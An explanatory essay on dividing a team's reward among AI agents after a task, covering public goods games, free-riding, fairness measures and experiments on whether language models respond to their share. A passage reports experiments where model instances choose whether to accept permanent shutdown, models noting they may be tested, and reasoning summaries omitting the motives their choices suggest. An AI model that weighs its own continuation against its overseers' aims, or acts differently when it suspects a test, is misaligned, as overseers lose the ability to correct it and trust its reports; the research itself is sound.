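# Dividing a team's reward after the task, and what it does to cooperation among AI agents

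## What it means to divide a team's reward after the work is done

Post-task redistribution means moving reward between the members of a team once the outcome of their task is known. The team members here are AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and writing to one another. Today they are mostly built on large language models. For example, one agent might plan a piece of software, another write the code and a third test it, for a customer who pays a single sum if the program works. Each agent also has costs, including computing time, tool fees and the other work it could have done. An agent's share is the part of the team's reward that it ends up with, and its private payoff is that share minus its own costs.

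Someone has to choose the shares, and the choice can affect the work. An agent that expects a third of the money however carefully it tests the program may well test it carelessly. Economists call this free-riding: taking a share of the team's reward while leaving the effort to others. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates it with a student project. The group receives one grade, the professor cannot see who did what, and a student who finds the work burdensome may rationally rely on the others, even though the project gets worse.

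### A game with three players

The public goods game is a simple numerical version of the problem. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses a three-player version. Each player has one point and either contributes it or keeps it. The contributed points grow by half, and all three players split the total equally, including any who contributed nothing.

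| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In every row, a player gets half a point more by keeping the point, so keeping it is the better choice whatever the others do. But if all three players keep it, they finish with 1 each when they could have had 1.5 each. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all are better off if all cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues told each language model to maximise its own points, and the recent models almost always chose the selfish action. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the benchmark's other games but kept its point in roughly 80% of cases in this one.

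A short formula covers this game and many others. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, compares what an agent's effort adds to the team's output, ΔY, with what the effort costs that agent, c. The effort is worth making for the team when

ΔY > c,

but it is worth making for an agent with share α only when

αΔY > c.

In the public goods game, an agent that gives up one point adds 1.5 points to the pot, so the team gains. The contributor receives a third of the pot, so it gets back only 0.5 of the point it gave up. It would gain only if its share were above two thirds, and three agents cannot each have that much of the same pot. Bengt Holmström proved a theorem about this difficulty for teams whose members cannot observe one another's effort.

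### How a later division can affect earlier work

The work is over by the time anyone divides the reward, so no transfer can improve a careless test. Suppose one player in the game has kept its point and the other two have contributed. The payoffs are 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4, compared with 4.5 if everyone had contributed. An organiser who can see the contributions then takes 0.6 from the free-rider and gives 0.3 to each of the others. The payoffs become 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3, which are more even but still add up to 4.

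The same transfer changes what the players choose if they know about it beforehand and believe it will happen. A player who expects the other two to contribute compares 1.4 from keeping its point with 1.5 from contributing, and contributes. (If every player who keeps a point must give 0.6 to whoever contributed, contributing is also the better choice in the other two rows of the table.) All three contribute, the total rises to 4.5, and nobody has to give up the 0.6. The players contribute because they expect the transfer, so a promise that the free-rider can later refuse to honour is worth little.

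Experience over repeated tasks can take the place of an announcement. An agent that lost out after one task may work differently on the next if it has a record of what happened. A language model has such a record only if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a memory. In their repeated games, Tewolde and colleagues showed each model the last three rounds and set an 80% chance that another round would follow. They left the ending uncertain because rational players defect in a last round they can foresee, when cooperating can no longer benefit them later. Expecting this, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) cite this backward induction to explain why cooperation in social dilemmas often needs an endless series of games to hold. They add that endless repetition also permits many other equilibria, some of them bad.

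Dividing the reward can also change behaviour through training, even if the agents are never told about the division and don't remember earlier tasks. A developer can run a task, calculate each agent's share, and use the shares to adjust the model's weights, which changes how a later version of the model behaves. If the agents expect nothing, remember nothing and receive no further training, dividing the reward determines their shares but doesn't change their behaviour.

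### Points, money and training signals

The word "reward" causes a lot of confusion in this field because it can mean points described in a prompt, money or credits held in an account for an agent's owner, or the numerical signal a developer uses in training. A scheme that works for one kind of reward may have no effect with another.

Points promised in a prompt exist only as text, so their effect depends on how the model responds to that text. Malenfant gave models a choice between a safe local payoff and a costly query that helped a partner, and varied the model's stated share of the team's success. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to helping very close to the share at which it became worth more to them than the safe payoff. But *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) found no response to a promise of payment. The study tested 23 models on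 eight tasks of the kind that experimental economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it ruled out any payment.

These results can be reconciled. In Malenfant's game, the points determine which of two actions is better. Belotti and colleagues' prompts already asked for the greatest possible accuracy, so offering money added no information about what to do. They explain their result by saying that a language model has no effort to adjust and always works at its maximum, which seems too strong. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and asked a panel of other models to compare the results blind. A direct exhortation to do well produced the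 better text in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had room to try harder. But when the prize for winning was an outcome the model had ranked highly, its text beat the text it wrote for a low-ranked prize only 51.2% of the time, which is chance level.

The size of the sum may not matter much either. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which one of the two players moves first. It made nearly the same choices at $50 a point as at $5,000. However, GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the money was again hypothetical.

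Real money affects an agent only indirectly, because a person or a company receives it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose treating AI agents as if they maximised money, and acknowledge that this rests partly on "conflating AI agents with their providers". They write that how the agents themselves respond to incentives is less clear and depends on training. The provider's incentives are clearer, since one that charges by the token gains from wordy answers and one that charges a flat subscription gains from answers that cost little to produce. As evidence they cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced a drop in its performance on complex tasks to two design changes: the model had begun to determine how long to think, and its default effort setting was now in the middle of the range. The changes were meant to save tokens and time, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen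 interpret them as a gain in profit. Either way, the agent's behaviour changed because people changed the product. A larger share of the money can therefore leave an agent's conduct in today's task unchanged and still alter it months later, once the owner has picked another model or setting.

A reward can serve as a training signal even if nobody owns it or believes they will be paid. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) is a clear example, because its "team" is a batch of answers that one model produced to the same question. A checker scores the answers. The algorithm then redistributes the batch's reward, keeping the total the same, so that correct answers receive more if they differ from the other correct ones. This is meant to train the model to find several ways to solve a problem. The reward is divided as it would be among separate agents, although answers cannot shirk or leave the team.

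### Fixed sums and outside money

Redistribution in the strict sense moves a fixed sum. The shares add up to exactly the reward earned (a balanced budget), so one agent can gain only if another loses. Malenfant's shares sum to one so that changing them shifts private credit between the agents without changing the team's score. The contracts in *CoopEval*, in which players agree before the game who will give points to whom, also only move points that the game produces.

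Bonuses and penalties from outside the team differ from the 0.6 transfer in the public goods game, which needs no outside funds. If a customer paid a bonus of 0.6 to everyone who contributed, contributing would also be the better choice (2.1 against 2 when the others contribute), but the customer would owe 1.8 each time all three members contributed. A fine of 0.6 paid to someone outside the team costs nothing while everyone contributes. If one member fails to contribute, though, the fine leaves the team with 3.4 points rather than 4, so its members have a motive to forgive it among themselves. For this reason, Holmstrom (1982) argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, free-riding creates a role for an outsider, who can run incentive schemes that do not balance the budget.

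Willis and colleagues make a related criticism of reward shaping, the common practice of adding extra reward to an agent's training signal to encourage good behaviour. It often works, but it tends to leave unclear where the extra reward comes from, and independent agents may have no reason to adopt it. A developer who trains all the agents can add to the training signal without a source for the extra reward, since the signal is only a number, but when the reward is money, someone has to provide the additional amount.

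### Fairness and stability

A designer usually wants a division to be fair and to keep cooperation stable. A division is fair, roughly, if agents receive what their contributions merit. The best-known measure of this is the Shapley value, an agent's average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed. Cooperation is stable if no agent gains by slacking and no group gains by leaving. The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. If three players each contribute and each receive 1.5, the division is perfectly fair, but every one of them would gain by slacking. Conversely, suppose two agents earn 12 together by equal work and nothing apart. A split of 10 and 2 keeps both in the team as long as the work costs each of them less than 2, but few people would call it fair. A division that keeps agents from leaving may also fail to keep them from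 slacking. *Internet of Agentic AI* (2026), which models teams of agents spread across a network, calls a division incentive compatible if every participant does at least as well by staying as by leaving. The lone free-rider in the public goods game, which receives 2 points, easily meets that condition.

### From cooperative games to language-model agents

The fairness side of the subject is older. Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 and later described it, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The theory takes as given what each group of players can earn and does not address whether they will make the effort to earn it. Economists studying team production took up that problem. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that team members shirk when nobody can separate their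 contributions to a joint product, and that a firm deals with this by appointing a monitor who keeps what is left after the others are paid. Holmström's paper followed ten years later.

Computer scientists met the same problem in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Willis and colleagues survey several attempts to let these programs, or agents, share their rewards. Some researchers gave agents an action for making gifts, others had them learn which payments would influence their partners, and Schmid and colleagues proposed a market in shares of one another's future rewards. Willis and colleagues propose a simpler scheme in which each agent commits once, before the game begins, to pass on fixed proportions of whatever it earns.

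Tewolde and colleagues point out that earlier agents had to be built for one particular mechanism, whereas a language model can read the rules of any mechanism and play. Work on dividing rewards among language-model agents increased in 2025. *Agent Exchange* (2025), a design for a marketplace of agents, calls for agents to be credited in proportion to their impact, to receive rewards that exceed their costs, and to gain nothing from free-riding or overstating those costs. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), Hua, Chen and colleagues had self-interested agents negotiate "post-task reward redistribution".

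### Agents with different owners

A company that runs every agent in a team can often do without dividing the reward, because it pays all the costs, keeps all the proceeds, and can instruct its agents to cooperate. The division becomes a real problem when the agents answer to different people. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect this to become common. In one of their scenarios, a robot asks another nearby to do a job and pays for its time and energy, while the second robot buys advice from an online agent on whether the price is fair. In another, research agents from different organisations compensate one another for tools and data, and need some form of credit assignment to work out how much of a joint result is due to each.

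Some of the infrastructure needed to divide a reward among agents already exists. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency's agent prepared a campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments, within a budget the agency had approved, to buy research from one firm and images from another. The system is still a pilot. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* reports that the three companies are working on common rules that would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. A scheme for dividing money needs at least this link to identify whom to pay. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are cooperating on protocols that let their agents communicate.

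The Mastercard agent, however, bought its inputs one by one from sellers who would be paid whether or not the campaign sold any protein bars, so nobody had to divide a joint reward. A team has to do that when the customer pays by outcome. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that several AI providers now promote this kind of pricing. Amazon, for instance, suggests in its guidance that a recruiting service charge for each candidate it successfully screens and each hire. If agents from three companies worked on a hire, none of them could know what the team had earned until the task was over.

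## Testing whether AI agents respond to their share

Some language models respond to their share of a reward and some don't, so a designer should check whether theirs do before calculating shares. The most direct test so far is Malenfant's game, in which an agent can give up some of its own reward to help its partner.

### The private-share experiment

The experiment uses a text game for two agents. Each agent has its own case, a list of options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In the first step, an agent either answers a question about its own case, which earns it 0.35 points, or gives up k points to find the unsafe option in its partner's case and warn the partner. Both agents then pick an option. An agent earns 0.15 points for picking the best safe option in its own case, and the team succeeds if both do so. Success earns the team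 0.5 points for each agent on it, or 1 point in total, and the shares determine how much of that point each agent gets.

To isolate the effect of the share, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script. The tested agent's own final choice was right whatever it did, while the team succeeded if the agent queried and failed if it didn't. An agent with share α therefore receives

0.15 + (2 × 0.5)α − k from querying, and

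0.15 + 0.35 from answering its own question.

The 0.15 appears in both lines and drops out. The two actions pay the same at

α* = (0.35 + k)/(2 × 0.5) = 0.35 + k,

which is the share at which an agent that follows its own payoff should switch.

Suppose a query costs 0.10, so that the switching point is 0.45. An agent with a 40% share gets 0.45 from querying and 0.50 from its own question, so it loses 0.05 by helping. With a 50% share, it gets 0.55 from querying, so it gains 0.05 by helping. In both cases, the query produces 1 point of success for the team and uses up 0.45 in cost and forgone local reward.

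The prompt showed the model both payoffs and told it to decide based on its own. Malenfant combined nine query costs, from 0 to 0.40, with a range of shares, and collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models. Separate questions checked whether the models could identify the action with the higher payoff. Four of the five always identified it, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did so 99.7% of the time.

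The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model helped. "All losing decisions" covers every case in which helping lowered the agent's own payoff, by 0.05 or more.

| Model | Helping loses 0.05 | Break-even | Helping gains 0.05 | All losing decisions | Mean error of switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 68.9 | 100 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0 | 0.024 |
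| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 | 46.3 | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 | no switch |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | no switch |

Sol and Nemotron chose almost exactly as a payoff calculation would predict. Their switching points also moved with the cost of querying. Sol's was 0.330 when querying was free and 0.738 when it cost 0.40, against predictions of 0.35 and 0.75. This rules out a simple habit such as helping whenever the share is at least half. The differences between the models' mean errors tell us very little, because Malenfant estimated each switching point by interpolating between shares 0.05 apart. The errors therefore mostly reflect what a model did at an exact tie, where Sol usually helped and Nemotron usually didn't.

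Opus switched close to the predicted share, but it helped more often when the sacrifice was larger. It helped in 14.8% of decisions when helping left it 0.05 worse off, and in 46.3% of all decisions in which helping left it worse off. The switching point alone does not show this pattern. Muse and Fable helped more than half the time at every share and cost in the experiment, so they have no switching point to estimate.

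Bad arithmetic did not cause any of these departures. In its written reasons, Fable typically noted that its own question had the higher payoff and then refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Muse sometimes followed the payoffs and sometimes cited a duty to keep others safe. These stated reasons may not be the real causes, but they suggest that a designer should worry about the game labelling the partner's bad option as unsafe. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, so models might give less help to a partner who stood to lose only money.

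The effect of a larger share varied widely between models. Raising the share from nothing to the whole team reward increased helping by 100 percentage points for Sol, 99.5 for Nemotron, 32.6 for Opus, 23.1 for Muse and 4.7 for Fable. A larger share makes Sol cooperate more only if it passes the switching point. At a query cost of 0.10, raising Sol's share from 10% to 40% would have no effect. A larger share would also have made little difference to Fable in this game, because it was already helping.

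### What changed when the partner was free to choose

Malenfant also let two copies of the same model play the whole game with equal shares, and varied the query cost, k. Helping is riskier here, because the team succeeds only if both agents query. If the partner queries with probability p, querying adds 0.5p to the agent's expected payoff and subtracts 0.35 + k. At a query cost of 0.10, an agent that maximizes its own expected payoff should help only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to help too.

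There are now two break-even costs. An agent does better by not helping once the cost exceeds 0.15, even if it is certain of its partner, but the pair does better with both helping until the cost reaches 0.30. Sol queried 98.9% of the time at 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. At 0.30, an agent certain of its partner would have gained 0.15 by staying with its own question, so Sol, which never helped at a loss in the scripted test, now usually did. Opus also switched nearer to the pair's break-even cost than to the individual's. The copies may have expected each other to choose alike, or they may have taken the pair's score as their goal, and the query rates fit either explanation.

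Fable changed in the opposite direction. It queried in 55.6% of cases when queries were free but in only 5.6% when they cost 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any query cost. One plausible reason is that the script guaranteed that a query would protect the partner, whereas in free play a query could be wasted. A designer who had seen only the 97.9% in the table would have expected Fable to be an excellent teammate.

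Reply format and team size also affect how to run such a test. Muse's query rate fell from 76.7% to 3.3% as the cost rose, which looks like a response to incentives, but the proportion of its replies in a usable format fell almost as far, from 72.2% to 3.3%. At a cost of 0.10, Opus queried 90.0% of the time in teams of two and 14.7% in teams of ten, while Sol still queried 96.0% of the time in teams of ten.

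### Telling concern for others from calculation

An agent that helps another at a loss to itself may care about the other agent's outcome or expect to benefit later, and these motives lead to different behavior once circumstances change. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. When their rewards conflict, the agent should keep cooperating if it does so out of concern for the copy, but stop if it does so because copies usually share its goals.

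In the experiment, each instance of a model holds a balance of credits in a fictional environment. Instances earn credits by completing tasks and pay 10 credits in upkeep every round. An instance whose balance falls below zero is shut down permanently. According to the prompt, credits can later be spent on whatever goals the model prefers, each credit is worth about a dollar, and there is no correct answer. The model then chooses between two packages of work, each of which determines how many credits it and another instance will earn.

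In one menu, the model chooses between giving the other instance 40 credits and taking some amount for itself. The amount at which it switches gives an exchange rate between the other's credits and its own, so a model that switches at 40 values them equally. In another menu, the model has 9 credits and chooses between earning the one credit it needs to keep running and letting the other instance have 10,000. In a third, the other instance is at risk, and the model chooses between taking 100 credits for itself and giving the other instance the one credit it needs to keep running.

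Choices like these cannot separate concern from calculation by themselves, because giving credits away might pay off later. Perrault and Wilder therefore propose four comparisons, each of which rests on an assumption that the researcher has to defend:

1. **Change whether others will learn of the choice.** Publicity should alter the value of a good reputation and leave any concern for the other instance as it was. If publicity changes behaviour, calculation plays a part.
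2. **Pay in something with little later use.** The models gave up some credits to get tasks they preferred, so a researcher can offer those tasks instead of credits. A model that takes on worse work in a one-off choice so that another can have better work has less to gain from it later.
3. **Change the description of the other instance without changing its usefulness.** If the model now treats it differently, concern is the likelier explanation. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive.
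4. **Change how useful the other instance would be as a partner.** If behaviour stays the same, calculation probably isn't driving it. If behaviour changes, either motive could be responsible.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed mixed motives. It valued the other instance's credits as much as its own when the prompt described that instance as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals, and less in the remaining cases. It often accepted shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a continuation but almost never did so for a fork, although the prompt described both as having its weights and full context. When choices were public, Sol became more generous with credits and preferred tasks, but no more willing to be shut down. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

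Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other instance's credits as highly as its own. It also accepted its own shutdown to benefit other instances and took less attractive work for their sake. The main exception was an instance that the prompt described as spending its spare resources on video games. Fable was more willing to let that instance be shut down. Making choices public had little effect.

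Perrault and Wilder interpret Sol's different treatment of continuations and forks as evidence of concern for others. But a model might regard its continuation as itself, in which case the sacrifice is closer to saving for its own future. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that the boundary between self and other is unclear for a system that can be copied. Fable's results are easier to interpret, since Fable was generous to strangers and publicity made no difference.

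In a third setting, the prompt said that the environment was an evaluation used in training and that each model's reward was its own average credits. Sol and GLM became much less cooperative, and Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models. This helps explain why the two experiments on Sol had different results. Sol never helped at a loss when Malenfant's prompt told it to go by its own payoff, but it treated some other instances as equals when Perrault and Wilder's prompt left the choice open. The stated goal seems to influence Sol's behaviour as much as the share does.

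Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing and suggested role can greatly change how current models behave, and that their results may not carry over to new settings. Some models also recognised that the set-up was artificial. In ordinary responses, GLM mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation 19% of the time, against 4% for Fable. Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses across all settings. These figures are minimums, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

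### What a model might want from points

Nobody can pay a language model directly, and Perrault and Wilder note that money might not motivate it even if it could be paid. As workarounds, they describe relying on the model to act as if the rewards in a scenario were real, or training it to value a made-up currency. Nobody yet knows which method better predicts how models behave in other settings.

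Preferred tasks seem like a more natural reward, but an agent's preferences may affect only which option it chooses. Sol gave up credits to do routine data annotation instead of tutoring, and described annotation in its reasoning summaries as easier or more reliable. Fable preferred a varied mix of tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly, so the promise of pleasant work may not make an agent try harder at unpleasant work.

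Points, like the promises of payment that Belotti and colleagues tested, probably matter little unless the model can use them to work out which choice is better. If a designer announces shares without saying what the agent should aim for, the agent has to guess.

### Payoff size, wording and model version

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change the behaviour of an agent that maximises its own payoff. If rewards and costs both grow tenfold, the point at which it should switch between cooperating and defecting stays the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs were penalties, multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. All five models changed their behaviour. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%,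 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. Several of these are small, cheap models, and larger ones may change less.

The biggest shifts came at the smallest stakes, where every penalty was 1 or less. At those stakes, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Moving from ordinary to very large numbers had no consistent effect, which agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4o played much the same at $50 and $5,000 a point. Malenfant's payoffs were mostly fractions, such as 0.45 and 0.50, so a designer whose scheme pays in whole dollars should repeat the test in dollars. The effect of payoff size also varied with the language of the prompt, but Han and colleagues caution that language was not the only difference, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

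In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1 and three versions of GPT-5.4, choose how much to take from a shared resource or give to a common fund, with an amount already filled in. The filled-in amount drew choices toward it in both games, but how strongly depended on the sentence that introduced it. The same model could follow the suggestion under one wording and almost ignore it under another, and wording that stressed the freedom to choose weakened the effect. The researchers had switched off the GPT models' step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason before answering might be less affected.

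Results also go out of date when a developer replaces a model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a similar period. Upgrading along either line would have greatly changed how much a team cooperated, even if the reward was divided the same way.

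### Why public goods games are a weak test of shares

Researchers have run many public goods games with language models, and the results conflict. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, put GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models, into groups of ten. Without intervention, the models contributed about 55% of their wealth at first and then gave less. Adding one or two programmed players that always gave everything stopped the decline, but the models gave less relative to what they expected from the group, which Hu and colleagues interpret as free-riding on the guaranteed contributors. By contrast, Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions from the even older Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose, with no drop in the last round. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies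 against human behavioural distributions* (2026) similarly reports that seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less.

A trend over rounds reveals little about how agents respond to their shares, because it combines an agent's response to its own return with its guesses about the other players. Varying the return is more informative. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, varied it in three-player games by multiplying contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. They report that cooperation in these games was sensitive to incentives, but their models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 for each unit contributed. It found no evidence that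 the return changed the differences between the study's experimental conditions, but this finding does not address whether the return changed how much the models gave.

Neither range of returns includes the break-even point, where an agent maximizing its own payoff should switch from keeping its money to contributing it. With three players and a multiplier of 2.9, a contributor gets back about 97% of what it gives, so keeping the money still pays slightly more. An agent maximizing its own payoff would contribute nothing at any of these returns, so it would appear to ignore them. Testing whether agents respond to their share requires returns both below and above break-even, as in Malenfant's test.

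### A test a designer can run

The procedure below adapts Malenfant's design to a team's own task. It needs one decision in which an agent can help the team at its own expense. Suppose that reviewing a teammate's code costs an agent $3 and raises the customer's payment by $10. The agent should switch to reviewing when its share of the payment exceeds 30% ($3/$10).

1. Write the decision as a choice between two actions, in the currency and amounts that the real scheme will use. State the agent's goal exactly as the deployed prompt will state it, and leave out any suggested answer.
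2. Script the teammates so that a review always earns the extra $10, and tell the agent so.
3. Ask in a separate conversation which action pays the agent more. If it often gets this wrong, fix the prompt before going further.
4. Try shares from 0 to 100%, with several on each side of 30%, and keep the team's total fixed. Malenfant used 45 decisions for each combination of share and cost, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Swap the order of the options between runs and count unusable replies separately.
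5. Raise the cost of a review to $5. An agent that responds to its share should now switch at about 50%.
6. Repeat the test with the decision described in neutral terms and then in terms of preventing harm, and with the choice private and then public. Judge the agent by what it chooses, since Perrault and Wilder found that Sol's reasoning summaries sometimes left out the motive that its choices suggested.
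7. Replace the scripts with the real teammates, at the real team size. If the agent stops helping, check whether it expects the others to do their part before offering it more money.
8. Run the test again whenever the model, the prompt or the payment units change.

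## Finding the smallest transfer that makes cooperation pay

Agents that respond to their shares will still free-ride if the shares are wrong, so a designer has to work out how much reward to transfer. Willis and colleagues show how to do this in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, for their scheme in which agents commit beforehand to pass on fixed proportions of their earnings. An agent that receives part of a teammate's earnings receives less when its own slacking reduces those earnings, and this loss can outweigh what it gains by slacking.

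In the simplest version, all n agents keep the same proportion s of their own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. If agent i earns rᵢ in the task, it ends up with

s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ,

where the sum covers the other agents. The budget stays balanced. The symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest proportion that agents can keep while each still does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. At exactly s*, cooperating and defecting can pay the same, so in practice agents should keep slightly less.

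### Two worked examples

In a prisoner's dilemma, let two agents receive 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. Without transfers, each agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. With transfers, the comparison becomes:

- **If the other agent cooperates**, cooperating pays 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 and defecting pays 3s + 0(1 − s) = 3s. Cooperating is better when 2 > 3s, so s < 2/3.
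- **If the other agent defects**, cooperating pays 0s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 3s and defecting pays s + (1 − s) = 1. Cooperating is better when 3 − 3s > 1, so again s < 2/3.

The level is therefore two thirds. If each agent keeps 60% of its reward and passes the rest to the other, an agent facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting, and an agent facing a defector gets 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When both cooperate, each passes 0.8 to the other and gets 0.8 back, so the commitment leaves their rewards unchanged.

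The same calculation works for the three-player public goods game, where each agent passes (1 − s)/2 of its payoff to each of the other two.

| Others who contribute | Contributing pays | Keeping the point pays | Contributing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5s + 3(1 − s)/2 = 1.5 | 2s + 2(1 − s)/2 = 1 + s | 1.5 > 1 + s |
| 1 | s + 3(1 − s)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5s | 1.5s + 2(1 − s)/2 = 1 + 0.5s | 1.5 − 0.5s > 1 + 0.5s |
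| 0 | 0.5s + 3(1 − s)/2 = 1.5 − s | s + 2(1 − s)/2 = 1 | 1.5 − s > 1 |

All three conditions reduce to s < 1/2. Suppose the players keep 40%. A lone free-rider then passes on 1.2 of its 2 points, gets 0.6 back and finishes with 1.4, less than the 1.5 it would have earned by contributing. The organiser's transfer of 0.6 in the earlier example had the same result, but the organiser had to know who had contributed, whereas this scheme only requires knowing what each player earned.

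Transfers work here only because they also apply to the point that a free-rider keeps. If the players shared only the pot, each would still get back half of every point it put in, and no value of s would help. A designer faces this problem when slacking saves an agent effort or computing time that the others cannot see or take a share of.

In both games, defecting changes everyone's payoff by the same amounts whatever the others do, which allows a shortcut. Let d be what an agent gains by defecting and b what the others lose between them. Cooperating pays when s·d < (1 − s)·b/(n − 1), which rearranges to

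s < b/(b + (n − 1)d).

The prisoner's dilemma has d = 1 and b = 2, which gives 2/3. The public goods game has d = 0.5 and b = 1, which gives 1/2.

### Why equal sharing works, and why to share less

If every agent keeps 1/n of its reward, it also receives 1/n of everyone else's, so its payoff is the team's average and it gains from anything that raises the team's total. Under Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, the total rises whenever an agent switches to cooperating, so cooperating is always the better choice at s = 1/n. The self-interest level is therefore at least 1/n, and often higher. In the public goods game, equal sharing would leave each agent with a third of its own reward, but cooperating is still the better choice when each keeps just under half.

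One reason to prefer the smaller transfer is that moving reward may cost something, such as a payment fee. Another is that an agent with a larger stake in its own earnings may learn its job better, which the experiments with learning agents below support. A designer can also calculate the level for two versions of a task and choose the one in which cooperation needs a smaller transfer.

But the smallest transfer has no safety margin. Suppose a designer believes that the prisoner's dilemma above has a level of two thirds and tells the agents to keep 65%. If the reward for defecting alone is really 3.2 rather than 3, defecting against a cooperator gives 0.65 × 3.2 = 2.08, while cooperating still gives 2. A designer who is unsure of the payoffs should therefore have the agents transfer more than the calculated minimum.

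### Paying different teammates different amounts

Transferring equal proportions of reward to every teammate can be wasteful when some agents affect each other more than others. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which an agent earns 1 point by defecting and provides 3 points to its teammates by cooperating. In the first game, the two teammates split the 3 points. In the second, the players form a ring and all 3 points go to the next player. The shortcut gives a level of 3/5 for both games.

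In the ring, though, each player needs to reward only the player that helps it. If everyone keeps three quarters and passes a quarter to its helper, defecting gives a player 3/4 of the 1 point it earns, and cooperating gives it 1/4 of the 3 points it provides. These are equal, so 3/4 is the limit. Willis and colleagues call this limit the general self-interest level, g*. It is the largest proportion that every agent can be sure of keeping when agents may pass different proportions to different teammates. In the first game it remains 3/5, because each player depends equally on both of the others.

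For less regular games, they find the transfers with a linear program, a standard technique for choosing the best values of several quantities under linear constraints. Let tⱼᵢ be the proportion of agent j's reward that goes to agent i, so that tᵢᵢ is what agent i keeps. The method has four steps:

1. For one agent i and one combination of choices by the others, calculate how much each agent's reward would change if i switched from cooperating to defecting. Call agent j's change Δrⱼ.
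2. Require that i gains nothing from the switch after transfers: Σ tⱼᵢ·Δrⱼ ≤ 0, where the sum includes i itself.
3. Repeat this for every agent and every combination of the others' choices.
4. Among all proportions that meet these conditions, with each agent's adding up to 1, find those that make the smallest tᵢᵢ as large as possible.

In a three-player game with irregular payoffs, this raised the proportion that every player could keep from 36.4% to 48.7%.

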